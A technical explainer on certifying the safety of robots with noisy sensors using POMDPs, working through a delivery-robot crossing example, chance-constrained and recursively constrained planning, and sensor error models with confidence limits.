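# Certifying the safety of robots with noisy sensors: probabilistic value bounds under partial observability

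## Planning with noisy sensors: the model and a worked case

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of a machine that must act without knowing its exact situation. The model lists the possible situations, the actions the machine can take, the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and the probabilities of the sensor readings in each situation. Engineers use POMDPs to plan the actions of mobile robots, underwater vehicles, cars and robot arms.

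The model also defines the probability that a given controller causes an accident. This probability is often too hard to compute exactly, but planning algorithms can prove lower and upper bounds on it. If the upper bound is below the permitted accident rate, the engineer has the core of a safety argument. The argument is only as reliable as the model, and it applies only to the controller the engineer analysed.

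### Why sensor errors call for a belief

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts with a robot in a large office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots a turn, and its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. Its likely positions can therefore be far apart. For example, the evidence may point to the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. The Kalman filter, a common engineering method for tracking position, doesn't work here because it keeps a running estimate with an ellipse of uncertainty around it, and an ellipse has only one centre.

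Acting on the most likely situation is simpler, but it can be much worse for safety. Suppose a crossing is free nine times in ten. Before any sensor reading, "free" is always the most likely state, so a robot that acts on it drives into an obstruction at one crossing in ten on average. The rule ignores how uncertain the robot is, which should decide whether it goes or looks again.

Some actions are worth taking mainly for the information they provide. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) gives the example of an autonomous car at a junction without signals. Slowing down first may be best, because the car gains evidence about what pedestrians and other drivers intend and can then get through sooner overall.

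A planner that relies on noisy sensors works with a belief, which is the probability distribution over the hidden states given all actions and observations so far. The planner chooses an action for each belief because it never observes the true state.

### The model and Bayes' update

A POMDP has the following parts:

- A set of hidden states s. A state has to contain everything about the present that affects what happens next; this is the "Markov" in the name.
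- A set of actions a, with transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for moving from state s to state s′.
- A set of observations o, with an observation model P(o | s′, a): the probability of each sensor output in each true state, including misses and false alarms.
- A reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s.
- A discount factor γ, a number up to 1 by which each later step's reward is multiplied once more.
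- An initial belief b₀.

Some textbook definitions of a POMDP leave out the initial belief. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) includes it, which is better for certification because the probability of failure depends on where the robot starts.

The observation model covers two sensor problems: noise and the inability to tell states apart. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, shows both with two states and two possible readings. A noisy sensor gives the correct reading in 80% of cases and the wrong one in 20%. A blind sensor gives the same reading in both states, however well it works. Repeated readings can help with noise if the errors vary from one reading to the next, but they don't help a blind sensor tell the two states apart.

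After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the reading is taken into account. The factor in front of it weights each state by how likely the reading is in that state. The denominator is the total probability of that reading over all states s′, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to 1.

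Kaelbling and colleagues apply the belief update to a corridor of four squares, in which the third square is the goal and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west. At either end of the corridor, a move into the wall leaves the robot in place. The belief starts at 1/3 on each non-goal square. After the robot moves east and does not see the goal, the belief is 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Most of the probability is now on the easternmost square, even though no reading distinguishes the non-goal squares from one another, because the update also uses the absence of the goal as evidence.

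A planner can also choose actions using only the current belief, because the full record of past actions and observations would not improve the choice. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2008) therefore calls the belief a sufficient statistic.

The planner scores an action by averaging its reward over the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues note that this seems to reward the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the belief gives the true probabilities of the states, because the state estimator uses a correct model of the world and of the sensor. If the sensor model is wrong, that answer no longer holds, and the computed accident probability may also be wrong.

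The model predates its use in robots. Drake's 1962 doctoral thesis at MIT, *Observation of a Markov process through a noisy channel*, dealt with observation, and Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) dealt with control. Spaan credits the idea of summarising the past in a belief to Stratonovich in 1960 as well as to Dynkin and Åström in 1965. Operations researchers then developed the model for problems such as machine maintenance, where inspecting a machine requires stopping it. Smallwood and Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) used this example. By the mid-1990s the model had reached mobile robots. Simmons and Koenig's *Probabilistic Robot Navigation in Partially Observable Environments* (1995) used it to track a robot's location and control its actions. Xavier, a robot built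 by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon in 1993, was one of the first to navigate with such models, and it travelled more than 230 kilometres, according to IDM Lab's *Agent Architectures for Coping with Uncertainty*. Computation held the approach back for some years afterwards. Most benchmark problems had fewer than 30 states until a solver that worked only at sampled beliefs found good policies for a problem with 870, according to Kurniawati's *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021).

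### A delivery robot at a crossing

The rest of the discussion uses a small invented example. A delivery robot reaches a crossing that is blocked with probability 0.1, and the crossing does not change while the robot is there. The robot may look at the crossing up to twice without penalty, and at any point it may go or take a detour. If it goes, it collides if the crossing is blocked and otherwise reaches its destination on time. If it takes the detour, it never collides and arrives on time with probability 0.95.

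The sensor misses an obstruction with probability 0.1 and raises a false alarm at a clear crossing with probability 0.2. Errors are independent given the true state. The permitted collision probability is 0.002 per crossing.

Nothing moves, so the prediction step in Bayes' rule leaves the belief alone and only the weighting by the reading remains. After one "clear" reading:

P(blocked) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.01 / 0.73 = 0.0137

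After a second "clear" reading, each state picks up its factor once more:

P(blocked) = (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.001 / 0.577 = 0.0017

"Blocked" readings are less decisive. One raises the probability of an obstruction from 0.1 to 0.09/0.27, or one third. The crossing is still probably clear, because obstructions are rare and false alarms fairly common. Two "blocked" readings raise the probability of an obstruction to 0.69. One "blocked" and one "clear" reading, in either order, lower it from 0.1 to 0.059.

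The second "clear" reading lowers the belief this much only under the assumption that the sensor's errors are independent. If the same patch of glare hid the obstruction both times, the second reading would add no information and the belief should stay at 0.0137, about seven times the permitted figure. The error rates are given in this example, but a real team has to estimate them from trials, with confidence limits.

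### Policy, value and safety margin

A policy is a rule that chooses an action from the belief, or from the history of actions and observations. The controller is the policy as implemented on the machine. Four policies for the crossing cover the main options:

| Policy | Collision probability | Arrival on time |
|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Take the detour at once | 0 | 0.95 |
| Look once; go if "clear", otherwise detour | 0.01 | 0.9765 |
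| Look twice; go if both readings are "clear", otherwise detour | 0.001 | 0.9779 |

The last policy needs memory because it looks again after the first "clear" and goes only after the second, and a rule that responds only to the latest reading cannot tell the two apart. The belief distinguishes them, since it is 0.0137 after the first and 0.0017 after the second. In this example, the more careful policy also arrives on time slightly more often than the policy that looks once. That result depends on the particular numbers and on looks carrying no penalty, so it may not hold elsewhere.

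The value of a policy is the expected total reward under it. For a policy that takes action a at belief b, the value obeys a recursion:

V(b) = R(b, a) + γ · Σₒ P(o | b, a) · V(b′)

R(b, a) is the reward averaged over the belief, and b′ is the belief that follows observation o. If a collision scores 1, everything else scores 0, and γ is 1, then V is the probability of a collision. For the two-look policy, the calculation runs backwards from the last decision. After two "clear" readings the robot goes, and V = 0.001/0.577 = 0.0017. After the first "clear" reading, a second follows with probability 0.577/0.73 and any other outcome leads to the harmless detour, so V = 0.001/0.73 = 0.0014. Before the first look, V = 0.73 × 0.0014 = 0.001.

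The collision risk is 0.001 over all crossings and 0.0017 over those where the robot goes. On average, 100 of every 1,000 crossings are blocked, and at one of these the sensor misses twice. The other 900 are clear, and 576 of them give two "clear" readings. The robot therefore goes 577 times and collides once. The requirement limits the risk over all crossings to 0.002, which the policy meets at 0.001. It would also pass if the limit applied only to crossings where the robot goes, but with much less to spare.

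Discounting can understate the risk when the value is a failure probability. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that discounting by γ is equivalent to a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the run ends there. That suits a task with no natural end, where a γ below 1 keeps the total finite. The crossing has at most three decisions, so it needs no discount. With γ = 0.95, a collision at the third decision would count as only 0.95² = 0.9025 of a collision, and the computed failure value would fall from 0.001 to about 0.0009.

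The safety margin is the permitted limit on failure probability minus the proved upper bound. The crossing is small enough for exact arithmetic, so the bound equals the true value and the margin is 0.002 − 0.001 = 0.001. In larger models, a solver usually leaves a gap between its lower and upper bounds. If the solver had proved only that the collision probability is at most 0.0015, the margin would be 0.0005. With a bound of 0.0025, the team could not certify the robot, even though its true collision probability would still be 0.001.

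A high expected reward does not by itself keep accidents under a limit. An example is the tiger problem, the closest published problem to the crossing, which comes from the same paper by Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent stands before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. It gains 10 for opening the right door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening points to the correct side with probability 0.85. If the agent starts with no idea where the tiger is, the optimal long-run policy is to listen until the readings for one side lead by two. With an accuracy of only 0.65, the necessary lead is five. By Bayes' rule, a lead of two at an accuracy of 0.85 still leaves a 3% chance that the tiger is behind the door the agent opens. Opening the door is still optimal because, with these rewards and penalties, listening longer would lower the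 expected reward. The tiger problem only penalizes an accident, whereas the crossing has a limit on accidents that applies no matter how much time a riskier policy would save.

Certifying a real robot takes the same steps at a larger scale. The team states the requirement as a number, measures the sensor's error rates, and writes them into the observation model. A solver then computes bounds on the value, and the team checks the controller that will run on the robot. According to *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026), checking a given controller with finite memory is tractable, although no algorithm can decide in general whether a controller that meets a given safety threshold exists. Calibration drifts and sensors degrade, as Kraske and colleagues stress, so the team also works out how inaccurate the sensor model can be before the safety claim no longer holds. The result goes into a safety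 case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use.

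## Stating the safety requirement as an expected value

A safety requirement usually starts as a sentence, such as "the robot must not hit anything". A POMDP solver works only with rewards and their expected totals, so the team has to translate the sentence into a reward function. Leaving out a time limit or the robot's task can produce a number that has little to do with safety.

### A probability as a total reward

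Take a set B of states, for example all states in which the robot touches an obstacle. Give a reward of 1 when the robot first enters B and 0 at every other step. The total reward of a run is then 1 if the robot ever enters B and 0 if it never does. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the fraction of cases in which it is 1, so the expected total is the reachability probability, the probability of ever entering B:

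P(reach B) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …]

The robot must receive the reward only once. Otherwise a robot that scrapes along a wall for five steps scores 5, and the sum becomes the expected number of steps in contact, which can exceed 1. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020) prevents this by ending the run when the robot reaches a state in B. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather and colleagues, 2024) adds a state that the robot can never leave and gives the reward on entry to it. Both papers leave the sum undiscounted, so late collisions count as much as early ones.

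If B is a hazard, a planner that maximised this reward would steer the robot into it. The team therefore has the planner minimise the value, or uses the value only to evaluate a policy it chose some other way.

### Avoidance over a stated mission

The probability of avoiding B is 1 minus the probability of reaching it. Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Computational Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, write it directly, for a safe set K and a mission of T steps:

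P(safe throughout) = E[1ₖ(s₀) · 1ₖ(s₁) · … · 1ₖ(s_T)]

Each factor is 1 if the state at that step lies in K and 0 if it doesn't, so a single unsafe step makes the whole product 0. The belief therefore has to include the probability that the vehicle has stayed safe so far, as well as its current position. An underwater vehicle that strayed into a forbidden zone and came back may be in the same place as one that never left the safe region, and its noisy sensors may not have detected the excursion. Adding a yes-or-no variable to the state, recording whether the vehicle has stayed safe, turns avoidance back into an ordinary reachability problem.

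A robot can meet a pure avoidance requirement by doing nothing. One of Bouton and colleagues' test problems is a rover that explores a planet where some rocks are good and some are bad. The rover meets the requirement "never pick up a bad rock" with probability 1 if it never picks up any rock. The delivery robot can likewise take the detour at every crossing, but a robot that meets its requirement this way is of little use. If the team also requires the rover to bring a good rock to the exit, doing nothing no longer works, and no strategy can guarantee success because all the rocks may be bad.

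Time limits matter just as much. In another of their problems, an agent on a grid reaches the cell it aims for with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips to a neighbouring one. Every policy then has probability 0 of avoiding a forbidden cell forever, because some chain of slips leads there from any cell, and over unlimited time such a chain eventually happens.

The delivery robot has the same problem. If it looks twice at every crossing, its collision probability is 0.001 per crossing. If crossings are independent, the probability of at least one collision after n crossings is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 9.5% after 100 crossings and 63% after 1,000. The robot meets its limit of 0.002 per crossing, but it will almost certainly collide at least once over a long enough working life. The requirement therefore has to state the exposure it covers, such as one crossing, an hour of operation or a mission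 of T steps. Converting between these units takes care if a dirty lens can cause errors at several crossings in a row, because the crossings are then not independent. The product n × 0.001 is still a valid upper limit on the probability of at least one collision, provided the probability at each crossing, taken by itself, is at most 0.001.

### Arriving without colliding

A reach-avoid requirement combines the task with the hazard: reach the destination, and don't collide before that. Both events end the run, and only arrival earns the reward of 1. The value is then the probability of arriving without a collision. This looks like the natural number for a safety claim, but it can hide the risk. In the crossing example, every run ends in one of three ways:

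| Policy | On time | Late | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look once; go if "clear", otherwise detour | 0.9765 | 0.0135 | 0.01 |
| Look twice; go if both are "clear", otherwise detour | 0.97785 | 0.02115 | 0.001 |

The second look cuts the collision probability tenfold, a reduction of 0.009, but raises the probability of on-time arrival by barely 0.001. The robot takes more detours when it looks twice, and one detour in twenty is late, so additional late arrivals offset most of the reduction in collisions. The arrival probability counts a late parcel and a crash as the same failure.

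This becomes dangerous if the detour gets the robot there on time with probability 0.94 instead of 0.95. After one "clear" and one "blocked" reading, the crossing is free with probability 0.941, so going now beats the detour. A planner that maximises the probability of arriving on time will therefore go unless both readings are "blocked". It arrives on time with probability 0.97398, compared with 0.97362 for the careful policy, which needs two "clear" readings. But its collision probability is 0.019, more than nine times the permitted limit and nineteen times that of the careful policy. Each hazard therefore needs a separate value, with its own reward function and limit.

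### Requirements about the order of events

Some requirements depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a hospital robot must pass through a disinfection bay before it enters a ward, and must not collide on the way. Its position at the ward door doesn't show whether it has been through the bay.

Linear temporal logic is a notation for such requirements. It combines labels on states, such as "collision", with operators for time: G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until). With c for collision, d for the disinfection bay and w for the ward, and with at most one label true at a time, the hospital requirement is:

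(¬c ∧ ¬w) U (d ∧ (¬c U w))

The formula requires the robot to avoid collisions and stay out of the ward until it reaches the bay, and then to avoid collisions until it reaches the ward. Bouton and colleagues reduce formulas like this to reachability in four steps.

**Step 1: turn the formula into an automaton.** An automaton is a small machine with a few memory states that change as labels come in. This one needs four:

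| Memory state | Collision | Bay | Ward | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not disinfected | Failed | Disinfected | Failed | Not disinfected |
| Disinfected | Failed | Disinfected | Done | Disinfected |
| Done | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The second step combines the memory states with the POMDP in a new model called the product, where each state is a pair such as (corridor 3, disinfected). The robot moves with its usual probabilities, and the memory state updates according to the labels. The observation model is unchanged because the sensors respond to the robot's surroundings, not to the memory state.

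**Step 3: find the states that guarantee success.** Here these are all the pairs with "done".

**Step 4** gives a reward of 1 for the first entry into one of them. The best achievable value then equals the highest probability of meeting the requirement.

The robot does not need to know which labels are true. If it drives through a place that has probability 0.9 of being the bay, the new belief assigns probability 0.9 to "disinfected" and 0.1 to "not disinfected". Entering the ward immediately would then succeed with probability at most 0.9. A planner can compare this with making a second attempt to find the bay, just as it considers taking another look at the crossing. The automaton makes the model larger than it would be for a plain reach-avoid requirement, which needs no automaton. In the worst case the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the number of labels, although Bouton and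 colleagues note that heuristics usually keep it to a reasonable size.

The third step can overstate the probability when a requirement never ends, such as "keep visiting the charging station" or "never collide". For these requirements, Bouton and colleagues look for regions where the robot could stay forever while meeting the formula, but they compute those regions as though the robot could see its state. Suppose two corridors look identical to the robot, but it is safe in one only if it always keeps left and in the other only if it always keeps right. A robot that could see which corridor it was in would be safe forever in either, so both count as success and the computed probability is 1. The real robot has to guess which corridor it is in, and it guesses wrong half the time.

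Missions that finish avoid this difficulty because nothing the robot does after finishing can undo the success. Ho and colleagues restrict their reduction to formulas for such missions and use a simpler kind of automaton. A requirement with a stated mission length fits this form because success means reaching the last step without a collision. This is another good reason to state the length when certifying a robot.

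### Penalties, cost limits and chance constraints

Even when the hazard has its own value, the planner needs a way to trade it against the task. The oldest method is to subtract a large penalty for each collision from the task reward. Any ordinary solver can then handle the problem, but the penalty is hard to choose. In the crossing with the 0.94 detour, suppose on-time arrival earns 1 and a collision loses λ. Below λ = 0.02, the best policy is the dangerous one, which crosses unless both readings are "blocked". Between 0.02 and about 34, the best policy is the careful one. Above that, the robot never crosses, and on-time arrival falls from 0.974 to 0.94. A designer who chose 100 as a precaution would get a robot that always takes the detour, although the careful policy was well within the safety limit.

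None of these figures comes from the permitted collision probability of 0.002. The designer learns what accident rate a penalty leads to only after solving the problem. For certification, another drawback is that a solver's bounds on the combined reward are not bounds on the collision probability, so the team has to compute the resulting policy's collision value separately.

A constrained POMDP has separate reward and cost functions. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost, from the initial belief, is at most a limit ĉ. The user states the limit directly, but its meaning depends on the cost. If a run can do damage worth 10 and the limit on expected damage is 5, half of all runs may do the full damage. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) objects that a limit on expected cost does not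 in general limit the probability of a violation.

A chance constraint limits that probability itself. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, brought this form to POMDPs and derived how to compute the "execution risk", which is the probability that a policy violates the safety constraints from a given belief onwards. The planner maximises expected reward subject to

P(the robot enters a failure state at any step | b₀) ≤ Δ

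where Δ is the permitted failure probability. This is usually what the safety sentence meant in the first place.

The two formulations are closer than the objection suggests. If the cost is 1 on first entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the expected total cost equals the failure probability and the two constraints are the same. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) similarly enlarges the state to turn requirements on a whole trajectory into a limit on expected cost. The important distinction is whether the expected cost measures the probability of an accident or the average amount of damage.

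Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) compared penalties with a chance constraint in *ConstrainedZero*. In one of their tests, an agent moves along a line and must stop near the origin, but it gets accurate position readings only near a light some distance away. Stopping anywhere else is a failure. For a planner with a combined reward, they had to try penalties from 10 to 1,000 to find the resulting failure rates. The chance-constrained planner, with Δ set to 0.01, failed at a rate of 0.01 (standard error 0.01) over 100 runs.

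That is convenient for the designer, but writing Δ into the problem is only weak evidence that the resulting policy stays within it. One failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%. The planner relies on a neural network's estimate of the failure probability, and it can relax the limit during its search. When Moss and colleagues retrained the planner with the limit held fixed, it failed in 66% of runs.

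Planning problems with chance constraints are also hard to solve. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) explains that the best action in one state depends on how much of the allowed failure probability the rest of the policy uses. The planner therefore cannot choose each action separately, as dynamic programming normally allows.

### When the limit holds only at the start

The same dependence has a stranger effect on what the robot does. In the earlier example with the 0.94 detour and a collision limit of 0.002, the careful policy has a collision probability of only 0.001. An optimal constrained planner uses the remaining 0.001 by sending the robot onto the crossing after one "clear" and one "blocked" reading in 1 such case out of 18, chosen at random. This raises the collision probability to exactly 0.002 and on-time arrival from 0.97362 to 0.97364. The gain comes from randomising, and *Reinforcement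 Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) points out that randomised policies are in general strictly more powerful than deterministic ones for such problems. But in those cases the robot drives onto a crossing that it believes is blocked with probability 0.059, nearly thirty times the limit, even though a safe detour is available. The policy is admissible because the robot does this at fewer than 2% of all crossings, which keeps the average collision probability over all crossings at 0.002.

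Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In their example, a rover must choose between two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A has the higher reward, but it is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks has a cost of 10 for wheel damage. The limit on expected cost is 5. The rover's sensor is correct with probability 0.8, so the expected cost of tunnel A is 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "not rocky" reading. The optimal policy enters tunnel A even after a "rocky" reading, because the average of the two expected costs is 5, which meets the limit.

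Replanning after the reading doesn't fix this. In a simplified version of the cave, the original plan has an expected reward of 12. A rover that replans after a "rocky" reading, with the limit of 5 still in force, switches to tunnel B and loses much of the reward that made it choose A. It would have done better to take B from the outset, for an expected reward of 10. The plan that is optimal at the start is no longer optimal when the rover replans, so an analysis of the first plan does not cover a robot that replans.

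Ho and colleagues' remedy is to apply the limit at every belief the policy can reach, and not just at the first:

expected cost so far + expected cost still to come ≤ ĉ

with later costs discounted back to the start. They call a model with this rule a recursively constrained POMDP. Under it, the delivery robot may go after two "clear" readings, where the risk is 0.0017, but not after mixed ones. Randomising no longer helps, because each action that the robot might draw has to satisfy the limit by itself, and it may as well always take the best of them. Ho and colleagues prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists whenever any policy meets the constraints. They also prove that dynamic programming works again once the planner tracks the remaining allowance along with the belief.

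They compared their algorithm with several constrained planners. The table gives results for one of these, with and without replanning. The first number in each cell is the share of runs that broke the recursive limit, and the second is the average reward.

| Problem | Constrained | Constrained, replanning | Recursively constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51%; 12.00 | 0%; 6.12 | 0%; 10.00 |
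| Tiger problem with a cost limit | 75%; −1.69 | 14%; −2.98 | 0%; −5.75 |
| Larger tunnel problem | 50%; 1.61 | 31%; 1.22 | 0%; 1.03 |
| Rover and rocks, medium | 41%; 11.98 | 18%; 9.64 | 0%; 11.77 |
| Rover and rocks, large | 36%; 10.78 | 20%; 11.17 | 0%; 6.61 |

The constrained planner does not guarantee that it will respect the recursive limit, so the violations are not a bug, but they do show that the behaviour is common. Removing it reduces the reward by about 2% in the medium rover problem and nearly 40% in the large one. Some of that loss may come from the solver, which had five minutes per problem and scales less well than its competitors. The solver is not guaranteed to finish, but when it does, its policy provably meets the constraints.

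The fault also occurs in models where the state is fully visible, which Gan and Mandal (2026) treat in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They limit the expected future cost after every history that can occur, and the limit depends on the current state. Unlike Ho and colleagues, they don't deduct costs already incurred. The best policy may then need memory, even with perfect sensors. In their example, two starting states lead to the same later state, where a rewarding action has a cost. That cost is within the limit for only one of the starting states, so the right action depends on where the run began. Finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is likely to exist. If the policy may use the history, Gan and Mandal can compute a nearly optimal one in polynomial time, with small violations of the limits.

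Whether to apply the limit at every belief depends on what the safety requirement is meant to guarantee. A fleet operator may care only about the accident rate over all crossings, while a pedestrian in front of the robot cares more about the risk given the latest sensor readings. Applying the limit at every belief can rule out a policy that meets it on average. If the permitted probability were 0.0015 instead of 0.002, the careful policy would still pass on average, at 0.001. But its risk after two "clear" readings is 0.0017, so under the recursive rule the robot would take the detour every time.

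## Measuring sensor errors and putting them in the model

The collision probabilities so far are based on an assumed sensor miss rate of 0.1 and false-alarm rate of 0.2. If a team estimates these rates from too few trials, or treats repeated errors as independent, the computed collision probability can be several times too low.

### A table of outputs by true state

In many robots, a neural network turns each camera image into a short output such as "blocked", and the controller acts on that output. Nobody has usable equations for the camera, the weather and the network together, so engineers often model only the errors in the output. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) treats the output of perception as the true surroundings plus an error, and focuses on missed detections and measurement noise. *Approaches to Analysis and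 Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) covers random jumps, noise and bounded bias.

If the network has a finite list of outputs, the error model is a table. The team records outputs in situations where it knows the true state, counts how often each output occurs in each state, and divides by the row total. Machine-learning engineers call the table of counts a confusion matrix. For the delivery robot it might look like this:

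| True state | Output "blocked" | Output "clear" | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Clear | 180 | 720 | 900 |

The first row gives the miss rate of 0.1 and the second gives the false-alarm rate of 0.2. Neither depends on how often the robot meets a blocked crossing, but overall accuracy does. On a route where one crossing in ten is blocked, the sensor is right 81% of the time. If a new policy sends the robot along a route where half the crossings are blocked, accuracy rises to 85%, but the collision probability of the two-look policy also rises, from 0.001 to 0.005. A safety claim therefore needs the error rates for each state.

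In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use the term control-based shift for when a new policy changes which states the robot visits but not the probability of each output in a given state. They distinguish this from deployment shift, in which the error rates themselves change. The error rates measured for each state remain valid under a new policy only if the state includes everything that affects the errors and that the policy can change. For example, if the robot now approaches crossings twice as fast and its images blur, the old rates no longer apply unless speed is part of the state.

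### Replacing a camera and a network with a table

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. From a camera image, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with confusion matrices from 11,108 labelled images, using five classes of position and three of heading. The heading table is:

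| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 | 7,035 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 | 1,972 |

Overall heading accuracy is 70%, but it ranges from 52% when the aircraft heads right to 96% when it heads left.

At each step of the model, the tables supply a random estimate of position and heading, a fixed controller chooses to go straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves to its next class. The controller uses only the latest estimate, so the analysis doesn't need a belief. Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a program that computes the probabilities of events in such models, to find the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees. The size of the model doesn't depend on the size of the network,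 and a calculation with the time horizon set to 30 took less than a tenth of a second. (Some solvers keep the network itself in the model, at a much higher cost.)

For a short run, the published probabilities can be multiplied by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centre line and heads straight has a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within three movements, and a 1.7% chance of exceeding the heading limit. In nearly all the heading failures, the network misclassifies a straight heading as left, so the controller turns right. The network then misclassifies the right heading as left, and the controller turns right again. Engineers would gain most by reducing those two errors, which can't be identified from the network's overall accuracy.

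Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, a set of rules on the network's internal values that rejects images the network is likely to misread. The guard accepted 82% of the images, and heading accuracy on those was 76%. The same hand calculation with the guard gives failure probabilities of about 0.4% and 0.8%.

The analysis assumes that the images are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that errors in position and heading are independent of each other. The first assumption fails if the light changes.

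### What counts as a state

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. Heading accuracy was 91% on the bright images and 54% on the dark ones. They then computed the probability of straying too far from the centre line over two stretches of 20 steps each, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9:

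| Lighting | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Pooled table, as if the light changed at random every step | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times the true figure for a bright day and just over half the true figure for the dark. The aircraft's position and heading are therefore not a sufficient state for this sensor, so either the state has to include lighting or the safety claim has to exclude the dark.

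The team may not know in advance how bright and dark stretches will alternate. Watson and colleagues handle this with a condition on the probability distribution over the aircraft's states. Suppose that whenever the condition holds at the start of a stretch, bright or dark, the stretch fails with probability at most ε, and that the condition holds again at the end if the stretch does not fail. Then the probability of any failure in k stretches, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This bound is valid but can be well above the true risk.

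The team also has to divide continuous quantities such as distance into bins, and the right bin width is hard to choose. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. Its simulated detector sees the obstacle with probability 0.5 at 35 metres and about 0.95 at 5 metres. A wide bin contains many labelled images, so its average detection rate can be estimated precisely, but that average is too high for the far edge of the bin. In a narrow bin the rate varies less, but there are fewer images, so the estimate is less precise.

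To correct for this, they compute a confidence interval for each bin and then widen it at both ends. They fit a smooth curve to detection rate against distance, and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes within the bin. In the simulation, the range for the car's safety probability contained the true value at every bin width they tried. Without the widening, the range contained it only for very narrow bins. The proof assumes that the fitted curve does not understate how much the detection rate varies within a bin. That assumption suits this simulation, where the true rate follows the same type of curve, but a real detector's rate may vary less smoothly.

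### From counts to confidence limits

Thirty misses in 300 frames suggest a miss rate of 0.1. But a sensor with a true rate of 0.12 would do as well or better in about one such trial in six, so the safety claim should use an upper confidence limit. The Clopper–Pearson limit is the miss rate at which a result this good or better would have probability exactly α. For k misses in n independent frames, the limit p solves

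Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i frames out of n. Statistical software gives p directly as the 1 − α quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. With k = 30, n = 300 and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.133. The collision bound for two looks is then

0.1 × 0.133² = 0.0018

The robot still passes, but its safety margin has shrunk from 0.001 to 0.0002. With 300 misses in 3,000 frames, the limit would be 0.11 and the collision bound 0.0012. The false-alarm rate doesn't affect the bound because a false alarm only sends the robot on the detour. The bound also depends on the probability that a crossing is blocked. With a miss rate of 0.133, it exceeds 0.002 if more than 11.3% of crossings are blocked, so the team has to measure that probability too.

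Scarbro and Mangal prefer this limit to the Wilson interval, a common approximation that can contain the true rate less often than its stated confidence level, especially near 0 and 1. Safety claims often depend on rates near 0. In 2,101 images, TaxiNet never classified a left heading as a right one, but the 95% upper limit on the rate of that error is 0.0014. Setting the rate to zero in the model would treat the error as impossible. Păsăreanu and colleagues left such errors out of their confidence analysis so that it would finish, and the result changed very little in the one case they could check with and without them.

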